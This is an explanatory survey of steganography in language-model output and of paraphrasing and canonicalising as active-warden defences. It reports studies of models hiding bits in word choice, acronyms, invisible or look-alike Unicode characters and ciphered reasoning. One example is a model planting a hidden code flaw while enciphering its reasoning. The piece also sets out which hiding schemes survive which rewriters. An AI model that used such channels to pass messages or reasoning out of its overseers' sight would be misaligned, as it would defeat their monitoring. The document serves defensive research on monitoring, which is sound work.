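# Paraphrasing and rewriting as defences against hidden messages in AI-generated text

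## Hidden channels in AI-written text and the idea of rewriting them away

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only the intended reader knows it is there. Cryptography scrambles a message but leaves the scrambled version in plain sight. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces steganography back to Herodotus, who describes a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are a new setting for steganography because their text can carry information that human readers do not see, sometimes without any person having put it there.

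A hidden channel is any feature of a text that carries information to one reader without other readers noticing. The sender is the model that puts the information in, and the receiver is the model that uses it. The receiver may be a different model, a later copy of the sender, or the sender itself a few paragraphs later.

A common defence is to have another model or an ordinary program change the text before the receiver gets it. Paraphrasing rewords the text and tries to keep its meaning. Re-sampling discards some or all of the text and has a model generate a replacement for the same task. Canonicalising converts the text to a standard form, so that equivalent versions become identical. Each method relies on the hidden information being in details that nobody needs.

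### How models write, and why people read the result

A language model writes in tokens, which are mostly short words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. At many steps several tokens would do equally well. A 2022 forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, calls this freedom the "null space" of natural language. For example, "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" do roughly the same job. If a sender and a receiver attach different meanings to four such phrasings, the choice among them carries two bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions, and a page of prose contains many such choices. According to the post, this can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards correct answers also rewards any pattern of wording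 that helps the model reach them, whether or not a person could spot the pattern. A commenter on the post had already proposed a defence, which was to train a model to rewrite the text while preserving its meaning as closely as possible.

The post is about chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why models need this reasoning for hard problems. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information moves through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory.

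That makes the text worth reading for anyone who wants to check on the model. Models that exploit flaws in how their work gets scored have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and an automated monitor can flag such passages for human review or block the action that follows. The monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that the older model GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far stronger reasoning model for this kind of cheating. But Korbak and colleagues caution that some reasoning may never be written down, and that a model could in principle use words with meanings that people cannot decode.

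Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model hides in its chain of thought and later uses itself. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) use the term this way in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, but usage varies enough to cause confusion. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) use it for illegible writing that makes no attempt to look innocent, in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They call the disguised sort "steganographic reasoning" and note that nobody has yet observed it in a production model. They distinguish both from hiding a ready-made message, which requires no computation in the hidden format. *NEST* (2026) defines steganography more strictly still, excluding legible text that merely hints at a sentiment, ciphers that questioning the model would expose, and justifications that a model makes up afterwards, since those contain no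 hidden information.

Models also learn from text that other models write. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people once wrote and filtered the training data, whereas language models now write much of it, filter it, label which of two answers is better and judge the results. The model that generates training data is called the teacher, and the model that learns from the data is the student. Developers can screen the data, but they will catch only the unwanted content that the screen can recognise.

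### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, introduced the standard story used to explain hidden channels in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells, whom later writers call Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter goes through the warden, who insists on being able to read it. If he finds anything in code, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Alice therefore has to hide the plan in a letter that looks innocent, and Bob has to know how to find it.

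According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles, for example, but must not reveal their location. The country that owned the sensor needed proof that the readings were genuine, and the host country needed to be sure that nothing else was being sent with them.

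Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example with a single hidden bit. Each sensor reading has two valid encrypted versions that decrypt to the same message. The host decrypts whichever version arrives, sees the reading he expected and correctly concludes that the message hides nothing. The receiver, however, checks which version the sensor sent, and that choice tells him zero or one. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because it is in the open but the host cannot detect it. A choice between two synonyms works in much the same way. Ordinary prose is easier to alter, though, because anybody can restate a sentence, while the host lacks the secret keys and cannot swap one valid version for the other.

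The idea of rewriting depends on the distinction between a passive warden, who only reads the letters and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, and an active warden, who alters them. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a wartime postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and soon saw the reply, "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning, but the reply suggests that the exact word mattered to the recipient.

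A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is a passive warden, so it has to detect hidden messages. Classical detection compares a suspicious message with a known stock of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for model reasoning, because collecting innocent examples already requires knowing which ones hide something. Looking for strange wording is also unreliable, because it can be a harmless leftover of training, and text with a hidden message can look normal. An active warden does not need to detect hidden messages, because he rewrites every message whether or not he suspects it.

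How well the warden does depends on what he knows and how the message is built. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, if he understands the communication as well as the prisoners do, and the content separates cleanly from the spare choices around it, he can replace those choices with noise and block the channel completely. If they can't be separated cleanly, he can only add random changes of his own to reduce how much gets through. He also has to limit his changes, because distorting the letters too much in effect ends the correspondence. A rewriter of model text is similarly limited by the damage rewriting does to the work.

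### Four kinds of hidden channel

A human-known encoding is a hiding scheme that a person could write down, such as a cipher, a set of invisible characters or a formatting rule. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher apparently grew so tired of cabinet leaks in the 1980s that she had the government's word processors encode the user's identity in the spaces between words. These schemes usually put the signal in the characters and layout, though a fixed list of synonym pairs would also qualify. The receiver has to know the rule and the secret key, if there is one. If the scheme has no key, anyone who learns the rule can read the message or write a program to remove it.

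A learned private code is a mapping from wording to hidden meaning that models develop through training or repeated interaction. It works like a couple's question about the babysitter that means "let's go home", which nobody else at the party finds odd and which the couple may never have explicitly agreed on. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that pairs of recent models can build such a code over repeated exchanges without starting from a codebook. The receiver needs a shared history or shared training to understand the code, and a monitor that sees only the latest message has neither.

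A statistical signal is a small bias spread over many token choices. It may not show in any single word, but it can be detected across many of them. Some developers add such a bias on purpose. A watermark, for example, slightly raises the probability of certain tokens throughout a text, so that someone with the right key can count them and tell that a model wrote it. With a suitable scheme, the same counting can also recover a short message.

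A statistical signal can also arise without anyone designing it. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that has no visible connection to the trait. In the standard demonstration, as Feng and colleagues describe it, experimenters instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl, although it has no key and decodes nothing. The student's starting point seems to matter most, since the effect is strongest when teacher and student begin as the same base model, though there is some evidence of weaker transfer between different ones.

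Semantic steganography hides information in what a text says, such as which facts it selects or how it judges them. A job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality and neat handwriting contains no false statement, but most employers will read it as a criticism. The receiver needs to know what the selection means, either by prior arrangement or, as with the reference, just from knowing the custom. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to convey a loan applicant's nationality through the general tone of its summary of the application and the points the summary covered. Anderson and Petitcolas discuss a much older proposal to encode a message in the places a short story mentions and their order. A censor would have to rework the plot to remove the message.

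Training may push hidden information into a text's content rather than its wording. Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting from its original way of writing. A commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* argued that these penalties restrict changes to grammar and phrasing more than changes to ideas, so a model would be penalised less for hiding information in what the text says. The post's author replied that this needed to be tested by experiment.

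The four kinds overlap, since "human-known" and "learned" describe where a scheme came from, while "statistical" and "semantic" describe where the signal lies. Anwar and colleagues sort channels only by location, into formatting, word choice and meaning, and cite codes that models have learned in all three. Under pressure from an automatic filter, one model replaced banned characters with look-alikes and banned words with synonyms, while the loan summaries carried their signal in the meaning. We therefore can't predict whether a paraphrase will disturb a code just from knowing that the code is private.

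### Where a rewriter can stand

The arrangement closest to the prison puts the rewriter between two agents, which are models that carry out tasks and message each other as they work. The receiving agent gets only the rewritten version, so any mistake in it, such as a wrong figure or file name, goes directly into the task.

A rewriter can also work inside one model's reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt propose to interrupt a long chain of thought at several points, paraphrase the text so far and let the model continue from the paraphrase. Sender and receiver are then the same model at different moments, and the rewriter is meant to pass on only the readable content. They prefer a weaker model as the rewriter because a stronger one might detect the hidden content and preserve it in the paraphrase. The rewriter has to reduce the channel's capacity, which is the number of hidden bits that reach the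 receiver per message or per kilobyte of text, but not necessarily to zero. It is enough that too few bits get through each stretch of text to support the reasoning in question.

The remaining place for a rewriter is between a dataset and the model that will train on it, where it rewrites all of the teacher's output before the student's training begins. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the rewrite can be slow and thorough. But the student will train on thousands of examples, and a bias too faint to matter in one of them can add up. Anwar and colleagues describe using this position to test for hidden reasoning by training one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on paraphrases, then comparing them. They warn that a paraphraser that damages the content would spoil the comparison.

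For each kind of channel, the question is whether rewriting removes the signal and how much accuracy and useful detail is lost. In semantic steganography, the signal is by definition part of the meaning. As Anwar and colleagues observe, a paraphrase that keeps the whole meaning therefore keeps the signal too, so the rewriter can remove it only by losing some of the content. A rewriter can remove a signal in spacing or synonym choice without changing the meaning, but a cautious one may change too little to do so. The effect of rewriting on learned private codes and statistical signals is harder to predict without testing, because nobody has written down which features of the text carry them.

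## What rewriting removes, what it keeps, and how the leak is measured

Paraphrasing, re-sampling and canonicalising differ in how much of the sender's text the rewriter sees and how many of the sender's choices it remakes.

### What each operation does to a text

A paraphraser changes most of the words, the sentence structure and sometimes the layout, but keeps the facts, figures and examples from the original. Roger and Greenblatt tested a plain paraphraser and a "context-aware" one. The plain paraphraser saw only the answer and had to keep all the information in it. The context-aware one also saw the question and had to drop anything irrelevant to it. If an answer about exercise opens with a remark about the weather, the plain paraphraser will probably restate the remark, along with whatever it signals, while the context-aware one should leave it out.

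A model that re-samples an answer also chooses the examples and line of argument again, but some information from the old text often remains. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Roger and Greenblatt had the weaker model GPT-3.5 write new reasoning, then attached GPT-4's final answer. In a variant, GPT-3.5 saw GPT-4's answer beforehand as a hint. Both methods discard GPT-4's reasoning but let its answer through, and a choice among five options can carry up to 2.3 bits if the sender sometimes answers wrongly on purpose. Both also lowered quality more than context-aware paraphrasing, which kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

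An ordinary program with fixed rules can often canonicalise text. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) used a program that converts equivalent character codes to one standard form and deletes invisible formatting characters. The program destroyed every message hidden in invisible characters but left every message hidden in word choice intact, because its rules do not change words.

Such a program works best where a specification fixes what each part of a message means. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built one that aims for "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of accuracy that users find acceptable but that destroys the hidden message. Internet protocols have strict, published meanings, so they could be highly confident that a warden can eliminate certain channels completely. Images have no such specification,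 so a warden can only add noise up to the point where people notice, and ordinary prose is closer to images than to protocols.

### Content and surface

The case for rewriting depends on separating a message's content from its surface, which is how that content is expressed. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) defines this separation precisely. Each meaning has a set of forms that express it, and each form belongs to exactly one set. A reader can therefore recover the meaning from the form, but the meaning alone does not determine which form the writer used.

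Suppose a text with content C and surface S carries a hidden bit B. An ideal rewriter keeps C, discards S and makes a new surface S′ using only C and fresh randomness. If the sender put B in the surface, so that C alone reveals nothing about it, then the rewritten text reveals nothing about B either, because it was made only from C and randomness. If the receiver can work out B from C, it can do so equally well after the rewrite. For example, rewriting removes a bit signalled by writing "the shipment arrives on Friday" instead of "Friday is when the shipment arrives", but keeps a bit signalled by mentioning the shipment at all.

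A sender can also spread one bit over both the content and the surface of a text. For example, an active sentence might mean "yes" when the news is good and "no" when the news is bad. If the content alone gives no clue to the answer, replacing the surface destroys this signal as well.

Huo and Xiang's model covers the case where the signal survives rewriting. The sender chooses only the meaning, and a fixed random process picks the form. The attacker, who corresponds to the rewriter, has separate limits on how far it may change the form and the meaning. If the limit on meaning is zero, the attacker can only replace one form with another that has the same meaning. The receiver looks only at the meaning, so it loses no information.

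A general result called the data-processing inequality puts a ceiling on what any rewriter can pass on:

I(B; rewritten text) ≤ I(B; original text)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about B. Rewriting can't increase this number. But the two sides are equal if the rewriter preserves everything relevant to B, so the inequality alone doesn't guarantee any protection.

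It also requires that the rewriter learn about B only from the original text. This condition can fail when the hidden bit is a fact about the task. If B is a loan applicant's nationality and the rewriter sees the full application, its new summary could reveal the nationality even if the first summary did not.

Mutual information counts everything in a text, even what no actual reader could extract. Anwar and colleagues point out that the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information, which is the information a reader with limited abilities can exploit. Deciphering a coded message adds no information in the strict sense, but it helps anyone who could not break the code. A rewriter can therefore make a hidden message easier for outsiders to read.

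### Where real rewriters depart from the ideal

Paraphrasers tend to copy phrases from the original, and any signal in those phrases gets through unchanged. Anwar and colleagues counted the pairs of neighbouring words that loan summaries shared with their paraphrases. A paraphraser with a mild prompt shared 46% to 74% of the pairs with the original, depending on the set of summaries. Another, told to disrupt every possible channel, produced text in which 68% to 84% of the pairs were new, but it also damaged more of the facts.

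Adding randomness does not solve this, because a random rewriter still works from the original wording and may reuse it. Dimgba and Williams hid messages of one to four bits in the choice of synonyms and had a small model rewrite the texts. When the model always picked its most probable next token, 1 of 104 messages survived whole. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, with three attempts per text, 10 of 312 survived, or about 3%.

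Some choices in a text are too hard for the rewriter to replace. The example chosen to illustrate an abstract idea can carry information, and Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may be unable to build an equally good answer around a different example. Their extreme case is a large prime number in cryptographic code, which the paraphraser may identify as suspicious but be unable to replace. They suggest penalising the original model for unusual choices, such as a non-standard example of a phenomenon, which amounts to canonicalising part of the content.

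Whether a detail counts as surface or content also depends on the task. Exact wording is content in a poem but surface in most business emails. Swapping two function calls in a program may be harmless or may break it, and it can take a deep understanding of the code to tell which. Anwar and colleagues' aggressive paraphraser changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", which would be fine in casual conversation but could matter to a lender. It also relabelled a year's expenses as a month's, a twelvefold error for any purpose. A rewriter that does not know what a text is for will discard some details that matter and keep some that don't.

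### Counting the bits that get through

Real rewriters let some hidden information through, and the capacity of the channel measures how much. Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender and receiver can communicate reliably over many messages, using the best code available. Researchers usually estimate it for particular hiding schemes. In Roger and Greenblatt's procedure, the encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. They also score the answers before paraphrasing, because an encoder that gave poor answers would not last through training, and again afterwards to measure how much paraphrasing lowers their quality.

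The simplest case is a code that carries one bit per message, which the receiver gets wrong a fraction p of the time. Its capacity is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that the errors create. *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026) describes 1 − H(p) as the fraction of the payload left after the sender has reserved space for error correction. This use of the formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common and equally likely to flip, and that an error in one message does not affect the next.

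One of Anwar and colleagues' codes used "employment" in every loan summary for applicants of one nationality and "job" for those of another. After mild paraphrasing, the receiver still gave the right answer 84% of the time. With p = 0.16, H(p) is about 0.63, which leaves about 0.37 bits per message. Accuracy gives a poor sense of the loss, because capacity falls much faster:

| Receiver is right | Bits left per message | Messages needed per reliable bit, at best |
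|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 84% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | never |

A hidden message can still leak when the receiver's accuracy is below 50%. Under the aggressive paraphraser, the receiver was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A receiver that noticed this could reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.04 bits.

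The assumption of equal errors also matters. If a rewriter never changes "employment" but turns "job" into "employment" 32% of the time, the receiver is again right in 84% of cases. The channel now carries about 0.47 bits, though, because "job" in a rewritten summary proves that the sender wrote it.

The simplest way for the sender to recover reliability is to repeat each bit. If the receiver reads a single message correctly 84% of the time, a majority vote over three messages carrying the same bit is right 93% of the time. Five messages raise this to 97%, and nine to 99%. More sophisticated codes need fewer messages for the same reliability. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn accept schemes that fail as often as one time in three, because error-correcting codes can then make failure very rare.

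Repetition only works if the errors differ from one message to the next. A rewriter that changes every "job" to "employment" will make the same change in the hundredth message as in the first. Li and Craver (2011) found another limit in *A square-root law for active wardens*. If a channel has no secret key, the number of errors needed to break it grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A text 100 times as long would tolerate at most about 10 times as many errors, so spreading a message over more text can make it easier to destroy.

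For longer messages, Roger and Greenblatt count how often the receiver recovers the whole string. If this happens a fraction f of the time with strings of n bits, they estimate the capacity as

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

For n = 1 this gives the one-bit formula again. A 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in 20 counts as about 1.2 bits. The estimate is low because it treats a string with a single wrong bit as completely scrambled. They tried two alternatives and their results changed little, though one gave 0.1 bits even for random strings. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) applies the same formula to a code with eight possible values per sentence. Paraphrasing cut the share of sentences the receiver read correctly from 96% to 55%, and the estimated capacity from about 39 to 14 bits per kilobyte.

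Counting only complete messages can hide a partial leak, but counting every bit the decoder returns can suggest a leak where there is none. Dimgba and Williams report that none of their messages in a code based on token probabilities survived rewriting whole, yet the decoder still returned 946 bits. Of these, 469 were correct, about what chance would give. With random rewriting, 1,067 of 1,968 bits (54%) were correct. They do not treat this as evidence of a leak either, because bits from the same text are not independent.

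### How small is small enough

A channel is closed when its remaining capacity is too small for the intended use. Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure is that 3 bits per kilobyte can get through paraphrasing under the right conditions. At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key needs about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 English words. A yes-or-no signal needs one bit, which takes a third of a kilobyte on average, or about 55 words. So the same rewriter might stop an agent from leaking a key in a short email but not from telling another agent whether to go ahead with a plan.

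Hidden reasoning can also require only a few bits of information. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, a model tried to match its answers to a user's politics, which required working out which of 18 presidential elections the user's biography referred to. Recording the election takes about 4.2 bits, and training the model to do this in its opening sentence raised the share of matching answers from 54% to 80%. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 4.2 bits would need about 1.4 kilobytes of text, and the user's political side alone would need only one bit. Paraphrasing seems much better at blocking long chains of hidden calculation than at blocking one useful hint.

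Small leaks also add up over a training set. At a hundredth of a bit per example, 10,000 examples could in principle carry 100 bits.

### Comparing a reader who knows the code with one who does not

Capacity does not distinguish a hidden message from ordinary content that gives the same answer. In the "employment" and "job" experiment, the receiver had to predict loan decisions that depended on nationality, but the applicants' finances alone were enough to predict about 70% of them. Some of the 84% accuracy after paraphrasing may therefore have come from reading the summary normally.

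Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap addresses this by adding a second reader. The receiver knows the code, while the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt the same task, first without the text and then with it:

gap = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

If the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. For the "employment" and "job" code, it was 28 points before rewriting and 12 after mild paraphrasing. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can exploit. In another experiment, on tracking coin flips, the receiver had learned four code words for heads and tails and gained 52 points from reading the encoded reasoning. A sentinel that had learned two of the four gained 37. The normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or about 0.29.

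A rewriter can shrink the gap between the receiver's gain and the sentinel's by destroying the code, which lowers the receiver's gain, or by exposing it, which raises the sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap and penalised it whenever the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap while preserving the receiver's gain, so it mostly exposed the code rather than destroying it. This helps someone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning, but not someone who wants to block the message.

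The gap depends on the task the testers choose. Anwar and colleagues used a simple cipher to encode the letters, but not the digits, in worked solutions, some of which contained remarks about being under evaluation. The gap was near zero when the task was to predict the answer, because the sentinel could still read the numbers, but it rose sharply with the amount of enciphered text when the task was to spot the remarks. The measure also misses hidden information that does not help with the chosen task, such as a watermark identifying the company behind a model.

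Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks can rule out every hidden message. They also describe a message that helps only in combination with a fact missing from the test. For example, the hidden bit might mean "yes" on some days and "no" on others. A receiver that does not know the day during testing gains nothing from the bit, so the gap is zero, but it can use the bit after deployment, when it knows the day. The sentinel also has to be as capable as the receiver in other respects, because a weaker sentinel can create a gap where nothing is hidden.

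### Undetectable and robust

A hidden message is undetectable if a warden can't tell that it is there, and robust if it survives the warden's changes. Hopper and colleagues count a scheme as undetectable if no warden with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing whether a source produces ordinary messages or ones with hidden text, even after studying as many ordinary messages as he likes. Their definition of robustness lets the warden alter messages, but only within limits. They proved that schemes with both properties exist in their model if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The proof does not settle whether hidden messages can survive paraphrasing, which may change far more of a text than those limits allow.

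When Dimgba and Williams rewrote all 104 texts that carried their synonym code, they destroyed 103 of the hidden messages. A detector set to limit false alarms flagged only 1 of these texts, so rewriting only the flagged texts stopped a single message. With a more sensitive setting, they stopped 72 messages but also rewrote 35 of 104 texts that carried no hidden message. These results support rewriting every text where the task can tolerate it.

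Roger and Greenblatt found the opposite combination in models that hid messages in invented acronyms and names. The results often looked odd, and a model scoring them for suspiciousness could rule out the most blatant ones. However, a paraphraser may keep an invented name because it doesn't recognise it as invented. The message gets through when the receiver detects it and the paraphraser does not. Assuming each independently detects the message with probability q, they estimate the capacity as nq(1 − q), where n is the message's length in bits. For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, about 2.7 bits get through on average.

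### Who adapts last

All these measurements describe a particular sender facing a particular rewriter, and either side may change its method afterwards. Suppose a sender can hide one bit in synonyms or in sentence order, and a rewriter has time to scramble only one of them. The bit gets through if the rewriter commits first, because the sender can then use the other feature, but not if the sender commits first and the rewriter scrambles the feature it chose. Huo and Xiang define capacity with the sender moving first, picking the best scheme in the knowledge that the attacker will then choose the most damaging response. Their capacity is therefore a cautious estimate for the sender.

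Roger and Greenblatt also let the paraphraser "play second", reasoning that a developer would train it after fixing the weights of the model it guards. They therefore left out schemes that exploit weaknesses this training would remove, including attempts to manipulate the paraphraser with instructions. But they did not train a paraphraser. Their figure of 3 bits per kilobyte comes from a model that followed a fixed prompt. A trained paraphraser might leak less, though a sender that had learned to exploit the fixed prompt might get more through.

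*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that a paraphraser caused about ten times as many bit errors when it knew the sender's strategy. The sender and receiver can gain the advantage instead if they develop their code with the rewriter already in place, and Dineen and colleagues found that agents who did so could adapt to the rewriting.

A sender may be able to get more through by switching among existing codes. Dimgba and Williams gave a simulated sender a fixed list of codes and told it whether each message had arrived, but nothing else about the detector or the rewriter. Over 48 texts, a sender that repeated its first choice delivered 10 bits per round. One that could switch to a different kind of code after a failure delivered 19 by the second round, mostly by switching from the token-probability code, which never got through, to synonyms, which the detector often missed. The difference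 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only six of the 48 texts produced any gain.

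## Ciphers, formatting and word-choice codes that people already know

The simplest human-known encodings work below the level of words, in the characters and spaces that make up a text.

### Characters that look the same or do not show

Unicode is a standard that assigns a number to every character so that computers can store text. Because it covers most of the world's writing systems and absorbed many older standards, the same visible text can often be stored in more than one way. For example, "Ç" can be stored as one character or as a plain C followed by a separate cedilla. The two versions look the same to readers, but a program can distinguish them, so the choice between them can carry a hidden bit.

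Unicode normalisation removes that choice by converting equivalent versions to a single one. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the software first splits every character into its parts and puts any accents in a fixed order. Two of the four standard forms, NFD and NFKD, stop there, while NFC and NFKC rejoin the parts where they can. NFC and NFD merge only versions that should always look and behave alike, such as the two kinds of Ç, or the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that may look different but represent the same underlying letter or symbol, including wide and narrow versions of a letter, the joined "fi" of some typefaces, superscripts, and the no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space but prevents a line break.

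This more thorough merging can change what a text means. NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25", which would ruin a calculation, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly. According to the Consortium's *Normalization* page, NFC is the best form for general text, while NFKC suits identifiers such as account names. A rewriter that uses NFC will leave some character choices available for hiding messages. Anwar and colleagues cite a model that got round a filter by writing the letters H and T in their full-width versions. NFKC would have converted these to ordinary letters, but NFC would have left them unchanged.

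No form of normalisation merges letters from different alphabets. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts, but Unicode gives them different numbers. The Unicode Consortium therefore maintains a separate table of look-alikes. Its examples of confusable words include "paypal" spelled with two Cyrillic letters and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. To compare two strings, software splits characters into their parts, drops invisible characters and replaces each remaining one with a representative of its look-alike group. If the results match, a reader could confuse the strings.

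That procedure is for comparing strings, and its output is not fit to read. The table groups the digit 1 with the lower-case L, so running a whole report through it would turn every 1 into an l. A practical rule has to be narrower, such as replacing Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones. That would fix the altered "paypal" but miss the all-Cyrillic "scope". A rule that also converted words made up entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes would fix both but corrupt some genuine Russian. The Unicode Consortium notes that a test for such words is likely to flag many legitimate strings, because the two alphabets share so many shapes.

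Other characters are invisible. Some of them tell software whether neighbouring letters should join or where a line may break. Bertholet (2024), in *localedata*, a proposed change to a system library, cites Unicode's rule that software without support for such a character should display nothing and leave no gap. Normalisation leaves most of these characters in place, so a program has to delete them separately. Dimgba and Williams's program did this and destroyed every message hidden in them.

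Deleting invisible characters does little harm to English, but some languages need them. In Persian, an invisible character that stops two letters from joining distinguishes the phrase "a letter" from the word "names". In Sinhala, the first part of "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without one. For identifiers, the Unicode Consortium recommends allowing these joining characters only where they can affect how the letters join, and a rewriter could apply the same rule to ordinary text. Some hidden choices would still get through, because most of the sequences the rule permits in Tamil look the same with or without the character.

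Spacing needs separate rules because normalisation does not change text made up only of the basic characters on an English keyboard. It keeps double spaces, blank lines, capital letters and the choice of punctuation marks. A program can easily reduce every run of spaces to one, but this would break code written in the programming language Python, where the spaces at the start of a line show which commands belong together. The rewriter therefore has to identify the kind of text before tidying the spaces.

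### Ciphers that a reader can see

A cipher that turns words into gibberish is easy to see. A rewriter can decode the gibberish, refuse to process it or copy it. If it decodes the message, the receiver still gets it, but so does anyone monitoring the exchange. If it refuses, it blocks the message but also prevents the text from serving its intended purpose. If it copies the gibberish, the message reaches the receiver still encoded.

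A model's ability to decode a cipher depends partly on how much of the text is enciphered and how long the model may think. Anwar and colleagues tested this with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. They took worked solutions to school mathematics problems, spelled out the numbers as words, and enciphered a random share of the words. A mid-sized model from the Qwen family had to answer each problem without first writing any reasoning of its own. It got 32% right with no solution and 92% with a plain one. With half the words enciphered, it got 67%. With every word enciphered, it got 28%, so the solution did not help.

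Those figures probably underestimate how much a rewriter could decode, because a rewriter can spend a long time reasoning about the text. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used reasoning about coin flips in which "Sun" stood for heads and "Moon" for tails. An outside model worked out what the two words meant more often when they forced it to reason about the text for longer.

A rewriter trained only to keep the answer right seems naturally to copy the code. Anwar and colleagues trained one paraphraser on coin-flip reasoning with four code words to preserve the answer, with no reward for making the text clearer. In the samples they print, it copied the code words line for line. The receiver's accuracy was 51 percentage points higher with these paraphrases than without any text, while a model that did not know the code gained only about 5 points. Another paraphraser, trained to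 close this gap, replaced the code words with "heads" and "tails", and the model that did not know the code then gained 48 points.

There is less evidence about refusal. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a hidden flaw in a program, then asked other models to find the secret input that triggered the flaw. Models based on GPT-5 gained less from the enciphered text than models based on the older GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer models have stricter safety limits. If the second explanation is right, a more capable rewriter may be more likely to refuse to decode a cipher, even when monitoring requires it.

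### The first large test of paraphrasing

Most hiding schemes that people worry about produce readable text, so the rewriter has nothing obvious to decode or refuse. Later work on such schemes starts from measurements by Roger and Greenblatt, who tested six schemes on a sample of 256 open-ended instructions, such as requests for advice or a short story, and on 254 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 did all the paraphrasing, with or without access to the question.

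Two of the schemes adapted watermarks. These need direct access to the model's token probabilities, so Roger and Greenblatt used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to run. The other four relied on instructions to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. In one, the model encoded the message in an age stated at the start of its answer, and in another, in its choice among 16 opening sentences. The last two gave the model a random string carrying 30 bits and largely let it choose the method. When asked simply to work the string into its answer, the model mostly used it as an invented name or acronym. In the "scratchpad" version, the model first planned a hiding method in private notes, and the receiver later tried to guess the method.

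Before paraphrasing, several of these schemes carried multiple bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, fewer than 2 bits per answer got through in almost every case. Only the acronym and scratchpad schemes got more than 1 bit through, and they also lowered answer quality the most. The scratchpad scheme's answers were poor partly because Roger and Greenblatt required a rigid output format.

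The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte combines this result with the length of the answers. Average lengths ranged from about 750 bytes, for GPT-3.5 on mathematics, to about 1,310 bytes, for the same model on open-ended questions. Two bits per answer is therefore 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte, so the published figure is cautious. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that Llama 2's choice of words in a typical mathematics answer had about 521 bits of randomness. In principle a sender could have used much of that to carry a message, but less than 1 bit of either watermark survived.

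A scheme that leaks an average of 2 bits per answer can still leak far more in some answers. By the capacity formula in the previous section, a scheme with 30-bit messages reaches that average when about 8% of the messages arrive complete and the rest arrive as noise. A sender that needs to deliver only one message, and can try in many answers, would soon succeed. The average is a better guide to hidden reasoning, which needs a steady supply of reliable intermediate results.

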